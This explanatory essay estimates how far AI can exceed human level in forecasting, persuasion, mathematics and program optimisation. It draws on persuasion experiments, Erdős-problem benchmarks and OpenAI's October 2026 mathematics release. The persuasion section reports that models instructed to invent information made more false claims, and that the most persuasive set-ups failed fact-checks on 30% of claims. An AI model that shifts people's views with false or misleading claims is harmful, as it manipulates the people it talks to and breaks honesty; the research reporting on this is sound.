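The amount of irreducible uncertainty also depends on the question. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. A forecaster that understood AI and economics much better than anyone does now might be almost certain of the answer. The relevant facts may already be available, in which case people are uncertain because they can't work out what follows from them.

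### Three estimates of the ceiling

Alexander then uses an analogy with earlier improvements to estimate how good an AI forecaster could become. His scale is based on Metaculus scores, where the average human gets about 0, the best AI forecaster 30, professionals 35 and perfect foresight 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, gets 40 to 50. He says all these numbers are approximate and that some are guesses from rough calculations that relied increasingly on AI.

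| AI's advantage over the best humans is as large as | Highest AI score | Average forecast for events that happen, when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets' advantage over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety's advantage over professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Chess engines' advantage over human champions | 85 | 62% |

The estimate based on prediction markets adds six points to Samotsvety's 50. It assumes that the gain from one change of method in forecasting sport and films will recur when AI replaces the best human forecasters in geopolitics, but nothing connects the two gains. If sport is unusually hard to predict, as Alexander argues, the estimate may be too low.

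The estimate based on Samotsvety adds the team's 15-point lead over professionals to its score of 50. That score comes from the team's own track record, which Astral Codex Ten calls "something of an advertisement". One reviewer thought 40 was more realistic, which would reduce the lead to five points and the estimate from 65 to 45. Some of the lead may also be luck, since people noticed the team because of its past results.

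The chess estimate depends on several further assumptions. Alexander assumes the best humans are about three pawns short of perfect play, and equates this with three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Kaufman's handicap estimates imply 200 to 333 Elo points per pawn, so three pawns would be 600 to 1,000 points. Carlsen's peak rating was 382 points above the usual grandmaster standard of 2500, which would make three pawns about 1.6 to 2.6 times the gap. The handicap also varies greatly with the time limit and how the engine is tuned.

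Alexander next replaces the gap between chess players with the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. His own figures give 95 if Samotsvety scores 50 (50 + 3 × 15) or 55 if it scores 40 (40 + 3 × 5), rather than 85. With Samotsvety at 40, and the same six points added for the market-based estimate, all three estimates fall between 45 and 55.

A more basic problem is that we can't infer how far very good humans are from the ceiling from their lead over good ones. In checkers, Marion Tinsley was perhaps within 60 Elo points of perfect play, less than a sixth of Carlsen's lead over a typical grandmaster in chess. If forecasting were like checkers, its ceiling would be barely above the best human team.

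Chess players can also see everything that matters to the result, so more computation can keep revealing better moves, whereas forecasters lack much of the relevant information. Alexander accepts that chess offers AI much better training data, but replies that he is asking only how close the best humans are to the limit. That answers the objection about training, but missing information could put the limit in forecasting much closer to human level than the limit in chess.

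### What a 54% forecast would mean

An improvement from 50% to 54% sounds trivial, but it is an average over many markets. Suppose that events priced at 50% happen half the time, and that the AI's probabilities are also accurate on average. It could average 54% on the events that happen by saying 64% in half of the markets and 36% in the other half. Of the events that happen, 64% would come from the first group, so the average forecast for them would be

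0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%

In this example, the AI disagrees with every market price by 14 percentage points. The same calculation for Alexander's other estimates gives:

| Average forecast for events that happen | Forecasts in the two groups | Brier score, against 0.25 for the market |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 64% and 36% | 0.23 |
| 56% | 67% and 33% | 0.22 |
| 62% | 74% and 26% | 0.19 |

Even the smallest estimated gain would therefore be valuable to someone deciding whether to prepare for an event. The largest would turn many 50-50 forecasts into odds of about three to one.

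However, the percentages don't fit the scores well. A forecaster with perfect foresight would score 100 and give a 100% chance to every event that happens. In Alexander's figures, raising the score from 56 to 85 adds eight percentage points to the forecast, so the last 15 points of score would have to add 38. A score of 85 is 70% of the way from Samotsvety's 50 to 100, but the corresponding 62% forecast removes only 24% of the market's squared error. The percentages therefore imply a much lower ceiling than the scores do, and Alexander gives no formula to reconcile them.

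## Persuading people

In typed conversations, AI systems now change people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. The difference was about five or six points on a 100-point scale in experiments published in 2026. Nobody knows how much more persuasive AI systems could become, because the limit depends on how far people are willing to change their views. Persuasiveness increases only slowly with model size. In the largest study, ten times the training compute added about 1.6 points.

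### How far listeners will move

Researchers usually present people with an argument for a statement, then ask how strongly they agree with the statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between their answers and those of a control group that heard no argument. If people start at 50 on average, even a perfect persuader couldn't gain more than 50 points. The true ceiling is presumably much lower, because no argument would change some people's minds.

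Nobody can calculate the ceiling on persuasion the way researchers calculated perfect play in checkers. A program can try every reply to a move in checkers, but a persuader gets only one first conversation with each listener, and nobody can find out how a different argument would have gone.

How far chatbots can persuade people also depends on the audience. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to ten points. The US effect may have been smaller because many Americans already had firm opinions of both candidates. David Rand, a senior author on the research, said that the upper limit of AI persuasion still needed investigation.

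### Debaters and canvassers against AI

The best test of AI against expert persuaders is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments involved 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The 295 human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The 19 canvassers in the third experiment had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The experts researched their issues in advance and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

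The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. Software randomly matched each listener with a person or an AI, without telling them which. Each pair typed messages to each other for two to ten turns, and the median conversation took 14 minutes. Listeners in the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders, which included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had instructions to argue from facts and evidence.

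The canvassers moved listeners 6.9 points (95% range 5.4 to 8.5). The AI systems moved listeners 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5), or about 12.8 points in total, nearly twice the canvassers' effect. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the blogger Tadepalli (2026) puts the AI's lead over the debaters and canvassers combined at about five points.

In the first two experiments, listeners were more likely to drop out when they had a human partner, which could have distorted the comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under the least favourable assumptions about the people who dropped out, and the AI was still more persuasive.

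### Real donations

In the fourth experiment, listeners talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The task should have favoured the canvassers, because their firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

In the paper's original analysis, the canvassers raised donations by 6.4 pence per listener over the control group, and Claude raised them by 17.2 pence. The difference was 10.8 pence, with a 95% range of 6.4 to 15.1. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

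By these figures, Claude was about 2.7 times as effective as the canvassers, while the abstract of the November 2026 revision gives a ratio of more than three. Either ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence, because it is calculated by dividing by the canvassers' effect. The range for that effect runs from zero to 12.8 pence, and if the true value is close to zero, even a small change in it would change the ratio greatly.

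The research is a preprint funded by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The revision also added "in text-based dialogue" to the title. That restriction is fair, because typing removes a canvasser's voice and face, and Hackenburg and colleagues say people may do better or worse in person. But they note that earlier studies found political videos only slightly more persuasive than text.

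The main measurements also came straight after the conversation. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 36–42% of the effect remained after a month.

### What more compute buys

Two earlier studies from the same research group measured how persuasion grows with the size of the model. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 people. A model of average size, with about 38 billion parameters, moved readers 5.8 points. Each increase of one in the natural logarithm of the parameter count added 1.26 points, so a model ten times larger gained

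1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points

Most of this gain seemed to come from basic competence. Small models sometimes wrote incoherently or strayed from the subject, and once the analysis controlled for this, size no longer had a reliable effect. The leading models of 2024 already wrote coherently and stayed on topic every time. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore expected single messages to reach a ceiling soon, at roughly 12 points, though they thought models trained specifically to persuade might exceed it. Their fitted curve doesn't level off, so the case for a ceiling depends on basic competence fully explaining the gain.

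Conversation then proved more persuasive than a single message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for the larger GPT-4.5. These figures come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, who tested 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 British participants. They also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
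|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |
| Picking the best of several replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Picking the best of several replies, companies' own models | 0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Tailoring the argument to the listener | 0.43 |

Each doubling of compute adds about half a point, and ten times the compute adds 1.07 to 2.13 points (95% range). At that rate, matching the improvement between the two versions of GPT-4o would take about 160 times the compute. Since the versions were similar in size, OpenAI must have made that improvement by changing the later stages of training, after the model had learned to predict text.

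Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between compute and persuasion among models that companies had put through their own final training. They estimated a gain of 0.32 points for a tenfold increase in compute, with a range from −1.18 to 1.85. The trend was clearer among open models that all had the same final training.

Picking the best of several replies is one way to use thinking compute. At each turn the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would persuade most. This raised a small, 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The method helped the companies' models less, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

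Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of all these methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up they tested. Among people who initially disagreed, the estimated shift was 26.5 points. These results show that chatbots could be more persuasive than the typical one of 2025, but they don't estimate the maximum possible effect.

### Whether the older results hold for 2026 models

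The newer studies compare models without measuring the gain per tenfold increase in compute, so the figure of 1.59 points has not been tested on 2026 models. Some evidence suggests that models are still becoming more persuasive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong correlation between a model's general ability and its success at persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models released in 2025 were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, while older models had only matched them. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect in that test and Grok 4 the smallest, so the developer's choices evidently still matter.

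The improvement looks modest, however. The newer GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points in the 2025 study, and the AI systems that faced the canvassers moved them about 12.8. The two studies used different issues, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no large jump. If persuasion still rises with training compute at the rate found in the 2025 study, a further gain as large as the AI's lead over the canvassers would need about 5,000 times the training compute. Better training methods would probably produce that gain much sooner, if listeners can be moved that far.

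A 2024 study of single messages found that no model was significantly more persuasive than a human writer. That result no longer holds in conversation.

### Facts, speed and patience

The AI systems' most obvious advantage is the amount of information they provide. In the contest with human experts, they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups of persuaders. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could not distinguish the remaining difference between people and AI from zero.

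Two experiments support the idea that the facts themselves persuaded people, which a correlation like this can't prove. In the 2025 study, telling a model to use facts made it more persuasive, while telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values made it less persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed an AI down to the debaters' pace, at about 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply. Its claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation, and coached debaters could then match it.

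This test changed speed and message length together, so it can't separate their effects. Listeners also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood by the AI. Those ratings fell by 6 or 7 points, compared with about 12 points for the strength of its arguments and how much listeners had learned. Patience and good manners may therefore explain part of the AI's lead, though no experiment has isolated them. In the donation experiment, listeners rated Claude above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them, including questions about tactics nobody had told it to use. They may have liked Claude more and rated it higher on everything as a result.

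Tailoring messages to each person adds very little, and lying doesn't seem to help. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. But their most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate, apparently because models pushed to produce more facts also produce more false ones. In those set-ups, 30% of claims were false or misleading enough to fail a fact-check, compared with 16% on average.

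Expert human debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, using a coaching tool that showed what it would have said at key moments, but they still lost to it at full speed. More time per reply might help, but the listener would have to wait longer. Seven replies at 92 seconds each already take almost 11 minutes, and the debater writes only about 360 words in that time.

In 2024, people wrote messages about as persuasive as those of the best AI models. An expert with a day to write one might still match AI, although newer models haven't been tested this way. To match AI in live conversation, where replies have to be quick, an expert would probably need software that finds facts and drafts replies, and the software would then do much of the persuading.

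### Persuasion outside experiments

Critics mostly accept these results but doubt that they matter much in practice. Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies the effects of AI, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful, but far smaller than you would expect given how cheap the conversations are.

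Tadepalli goes further and argues that the advantage disappears outside experiments. In one campaign before the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10–20% of those kept talking for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 long conversations per 100,000 voters targeted. He also notes that Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements and then did worse than the polls had predicted. The election result is weak evidence, because many things affect an election and an advertisement isn't a conversation. The low reply rate is a better argument, though it would also limit a human canvasser sending the same texts.

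The experiments are strong evidence against the broad claim that trained humans are already near the limit of persuasion. The AI systems had nearly twice the effect of the canvassers, on questions where many people already had opinions. The experiments bear less directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving away part of a £1 bonus goes against a person's interests only very slightly. Nobody has yet compared AI with trained people when the listener stands to lose a large sum.

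## Mathematics, algorithm design and program optimisation

In mathematics and program optimisation, published records and open problems mark the limit of what people have achieved. AI systems have beaten many records since 2025, most of them by tiny margins. They have also begun to solve problems that specialists had worked on for decades. Of 68 important problems that were open in August 2026, 17 had been solved by the end of October, many of them by AI. This proves that there was room above what people had achieved, but it is weaker evidence of room above what the best people could have achieved, because some of these problems had attracted very little human effort.

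### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. It suits problems where good answers are hard to find but easy to score. One example is the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions but is unknown in 11 dimensions. One program can propose positions for the spheres, and another can check for overlaps and count the spheres.

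Both Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the method as a loop:

1. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any program's output.
2. The software picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
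3. A language model rewrites parts of them.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new version.
5. The software keeps the correct programs with the highest scores and goes back to step 2.

AlphaEvolve develops several separate populations of programs, and keeps some programs because they differ from the rest in length or complexity. If it kept only the best program, it could get stuck on an idea that can't be improved.

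The loop uses thinking compute and leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses similar scores to retrain the model. The loop also depends on a good evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. The people who set up the problems therefore deserve part of the credit for AlphaEvolve's records.

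### Records matched and beaten

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on about 50 mathematical problems and reported that the system matched the best known result on roughly 75% of them and beat it on roughly 20%.

The most famous improvement was in multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that works for complex numbers and takes 48, which is 2% fewer than the record that had stood for 56 years. In the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, it raised the record from 592 spheres to 593, a gain of 0.2%.

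A small gain can leave a lot of room for improvement. Mathematicians had proved that no more than 868 spheres could touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. Raising the record from 592 to 593 closed less than 0.4% of the gap between the old record and the true maximum if 868 is possible, but all of it if 593 is the maximum.

Matching a record is just as hard to interpret. Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), the system rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. It also found an arrangement of tiles, for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, that has been proved to be the best possible. Most of the other records have no such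 proof, so there may be better constructions that neither people nor AlphaEvolve have found.

Reaching AlphaEvolve's level no longer requires Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. It can run on language models that anyone can download.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

A list of problems that AI has solved doesn't show how often AI fails. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős avoids this limitation by using a list of problems set in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and included only those that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them.

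In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none. In further attempts, often with larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

By 29 October the total had risen to 17, or 25% of the list, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single OpenAI release that month.

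The benchmark probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a solution counts only if the model also writes it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Burnham, who announced the benchmark for Epoch AI, gives an example of how much work this can take. An OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem, a famous Erdős problem, was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the original could cite.

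### What each result costs

Adamczewski and Bloom published the cost of every successful attempt by Astra, including those outside the official test:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
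| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | unsolved | 0 of 172 | none |

The cost per solution depends heavily on which attempts are counted. The cheapest successful attempts on the five problems cost $1,586 in total, or about $320 a problem. The official test cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

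Nearly all the money went on failed attempts. The 14 successful ones cost $4,566, about 2% of the total. If a company announces only the cost of the solutions it found, that figure is therefore likely to be far below the cost of finding more.

Extra spending also brought diminishing returns. Going from the official test to the full set of attempts cost about $200,000 more and solved three more problems, or about $67,000 each. Some of that money went on solving problems 74 and 126 again, so a better plan would have cost less. But a better plan couldn't have made the 172 failed attempts on the other 56 problems succeed. If those attempts all had the same chance of success, it was probably below 2%.

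Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on all ten attempts and the 56 others on none. Most of the problems were therefore either well within its reach or well beyond it, and a second or third attempt would make much difference on only a few. Failed attempts in the official test also cost about $550 each instead of $300, because Epoch had to guess Astra's prices before OpenAI published them. With the extra money, Astra found only one more solution, the disproof of problem 1, which cost $405 and didn't count towards the official score.

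First Proof (2026), another test, found a similar pattern on easier material. It gave AI systems ten research problems that people had already solved in 12 pages or less. Astra alone solved seven for $36, or about $5 each. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that makes many calls to Astra, solved nine for $1,888, so each of the two additional solutions added over $900 to the cost.

A better model can change these costs quickly. In the previous round of First Proof, ProofCouncil had solved seven problems for $3,200, though the problems were different. On the Erdős list, Epoch spent over $220,000 on Astra and solved five problems. Within two months the total had risen to 17, largely because of a newer OpenAI model that typically used only a few hours of computation per result. Astra's failures were evidence of its own limits but showed little about how much could be proved.

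### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by this newer, unreleased model. They cover 372 open problems, or families of related ones, from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of these problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claims some result on about 9% of those tried and a full solution on about 6%.

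OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most thorough consumer product. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this costs $100 to $1,000. OpenAI hasn't said how much it spent on the problems its model failed to solve. If it spent as much on each failure as on each success, the cost per result would be about 11 times as high, or $1,100 to $11,000. The upper end would be close to the $10,000 for Astra in Epoch's test, but for a much broader set of problems.

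A few results cost far more. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports two mathematicians' claim that OpenAI spent about $15 million on computing power for the solution. The claim is part of a dispute over whether the company used their ideas, and OpenAI denies the allegations.

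Checking the manuscripts will take much longer than producing them. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated the main argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Elsewhere in the release, an error in one result could likewise undermine others that depend on it. A claimed answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, a famous question about which equations an algorithm can decide, relies on two other new results from the release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

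Leech and colleagues say 42% of the results have complete Lean proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127 out of 372, or 34%. OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, which may explain the difference. If only the 42% are correct, the model still made progress on about 4% of the 4,000 problems it tried.

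Even when a Lean proof is valid, someone has to check that the statement it proves matches the original problem. Nobody had confirmed this when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes solution doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but with a different argument.

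By late November mathematicians had checked only part of the release. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area of number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs, which are more than half of the total.

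### Scores with no upper limit

Gains are easier to measure in program optimisation, because a program's running time shows how large they are. Anthropic asks its models to speed up code that trains a small language model. It reports that its best model achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

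If the original code took an hour to run, the person would cut that to 15 minutes, the 2025 model to 20 minutes and the 2026 model to about 70 seconds. The 2026 model therefore went far past what a skilled person can do in a working day. It is less clear how far it went past the best human level, because Anthropic's figure is for eight hours of work by a skilled person, who may not be the best. A specialist with a month might also reach a speedup of 52 times, or might get no further than 10 times.

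The speed-up also depends on the starting code. Standard techniques can make slow code many times faster, but code that experts have already tuned may speed up by only a few per cent.

In the heuristic contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, AI faces stronger human opponents. Entrants write programs for problems such as planning routes or schedules, where finding the perfect answer is impractical and every improvement raises the score. At the site's world finals in July 2025, 12 of the best human competitors and an OpenAI system had ten hours to work on one problem. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer, won, scoring about 9.5% higher than the OpenAI system, which came second. In December 2025 a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a regular four-hour contest with about 800 entrants, using roughly $1,300 of computation.

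The two contests had different problems and entrants, so they don't show exactly when AI overtook people. Both were also short. An AI system can write and test many more programs than a person in four hours, but this advantage might shrink if people had weeks to find a better approach. The scores also don't show how far the winner was from the best possible answer.

### When a broken record shows room above human level

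An AI result that beats a human record is better evidence about the limits of human ability if people had tried hard to beat the record themselves, and often they hadn't. As late as August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come on Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom say many of the Erdős problems that AI solved early on were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Mathematicians had forgotten some of them until Bloom's website made them popular. The early successes may therefore have been due to a large supply of neglected questions.

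Even a famous problem may have too few people able and willing to work on it. In October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists checked the Lean statement and accepted the result on 10 November, though they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

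Some human mathematicians had also come closer to the new results than the announcements implied. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting of the ten results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

Reporting bias makes the share of problems that AI can solve look too high. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI has said it tried about 4,000 problems, but it hasn't named the ones its model failed to solve, though Sutherland has asked it to. Some mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. In that case the 4,000 would be a poor sample of the problems people care about. An earlier AI search tried all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available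 in a public Lean collection and settled nine, or 2.5%.

These objections are all weak against the 17 solutions on Bloom's list, because he chose the problems before anyone had solved them and most had received a great deal of attention in recent decades. The solutions are the best evidence so far that AI can go beyond what the leading people in a field have managed. They can't show what share of the remaining 51 problems are solvable. Each problem has one answer, so a proof leaves no room for improvement on that problem, and the remaining room is in solving more problems.

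How far AI can go past human level in mathematics therefore depends on how much expert time each problem is assumed to get. There is a lot of room above what the world's mathematicians have had time to do, because a model can work on 4,000 problems in a few weeks. There is probably much less room above what they could do if dozens of experts spent years on each problem, though nobody knows how much less.

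### Small gains and large ones

A count of broken records gives an extra sphere in 11 dimensions the same weight as a breakthrough. The first problem on Bloom's list shows the difference. The goal is to find n whole numbers such that no two different selections from them have the same sum, with the largest number as small as possible. The powers of two always work, so for n = 4 we can use 1, 2, 4 and 8. But 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is 7 instead of 8.

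With powers of two, the largest number is 0.5 × 2^n. Mathematicians had gradually reduced this to about 0.22 × 2^n for large n. Erdős, who dated the problem to 1931, conjectured that the largest number can never go below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough, whereas a typical record-breaking program would have looked for a fraction slightly below 0.22. Astra's proof doesn't show how large n must be.

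Some results in the October release also look large when measured against a known or conjectured limit:

| Quantity | Before | After | Limit | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 868 or less | 0.4% or more |
| Exponent for multiplying large matrices | 2.371 | 2.25 (claimed) | 2 or more | 33% or more |
| Edge of the region that can contain zeros of the Riemann zeta function | 1 | 7/8 | 1/2 | 25% |

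The matrix exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. Doubling the length of each side multiplies the work by about 5.2 with an exponent of 2.371 and by about 4.8 with an exponent of 2.25. The exponent can't fall below 2, because doubling the sides gives four times as many numbers to write down.

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, holds that all the important zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Until October, mathematicians couldn't rule out real parts anywhere between 1/2 and 1, except in a thin region next to 1 that narrows as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and this result has a Lean proof. The bound limits the error in the standard estimate of the number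 of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^24, that is about 10^21, compared with about 10^12 if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Large gains seem to be rare and to take a lot of computation. OpenAI says the zeta result didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more than three hours of computation. They also quote a description of the result as having "nothing much" original in it, since its main contribution was to make two existing methods work together. So a gain can be very large without a radically new idea.

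A gain's mathematical size is also a poor guide to its practical value. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, relays that nobody has yet found a case where the new method for multiplying matrices is faster in practice. AlphaEvolve's gains on Google's software were much smaller but immediately useful. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one important step in training Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Small speed gains can also multiply when they apply to the same program, so seventy separate 1% improvements would make it twice as fast. Slightly better sphere arrangements, each in a different number of dimensions, don't multiply in this way.

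## General capability and AI research: whether the pattern carries over

No scale measures general ability the way Elo measures chess, so nobody can say how much room there is above the most capable people. Game programs passed human level without slowing down, which suggests that human level isn't a natural stopping point, but they don't show how far general ability could go. Much of the debate is therefore about AI research, where more capable systems could help build even more capable ones. In a rough estimate from September 2026, this feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself. With other plausible inputs, the estimate would be above that threshold.

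### From the village idiot to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost side by side on the scale of intelligence, with the chimpanzee and the mouse far below, because human brains are nearly identical to one another compared with those of other animals. He says people wrongly imagine a mouse, a chimpanzee, an average person and Einstein at roughly equal intervals.

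If he is right, AI could pass through the whole human range very quickly. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander (2017) imagines an AI that reaches mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030. For all anyone knows, it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

Game programs took much longer than a day. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts collected the dates for chess in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The first complete chess program, in 1957, played at about the level of a human beginner. In 2006 Rybka became the first program with a higher rating than any human had reached, 49 years later. The other figures here come from AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* and from Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*:

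| Game | Range covered | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to above the best human | 49 years |
| Checkers | Good amateur to world class | 40 years |
| Go | Most of the human range | 25 years |
| Backgammon | Most of the human range | 20 years |
| The quiz show Jeopardy! | Lower champion level to above the best human | 2 to 3 years |

The same chess data support another part of Yudkowsky's view, that nothing special happens at human level. Programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, a gain of 47 points a year since 2006. These rates are approximate, because the rating of 800 has no reliable source and the later ratings come mostly from games between programs. Still, the ratings show no sign that progress slowed as programs passed the world champion.

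### Why the human range looks so wide

Grace and Alexander both try to explain how people with such similar brains can differ so much in ability. Grace's explanation is that harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people differ in how many faults they carry. Similarly, two cars of the same model can perform differently if one has a broken part. We can learn little from that difference about how hard it would be to design a better model.

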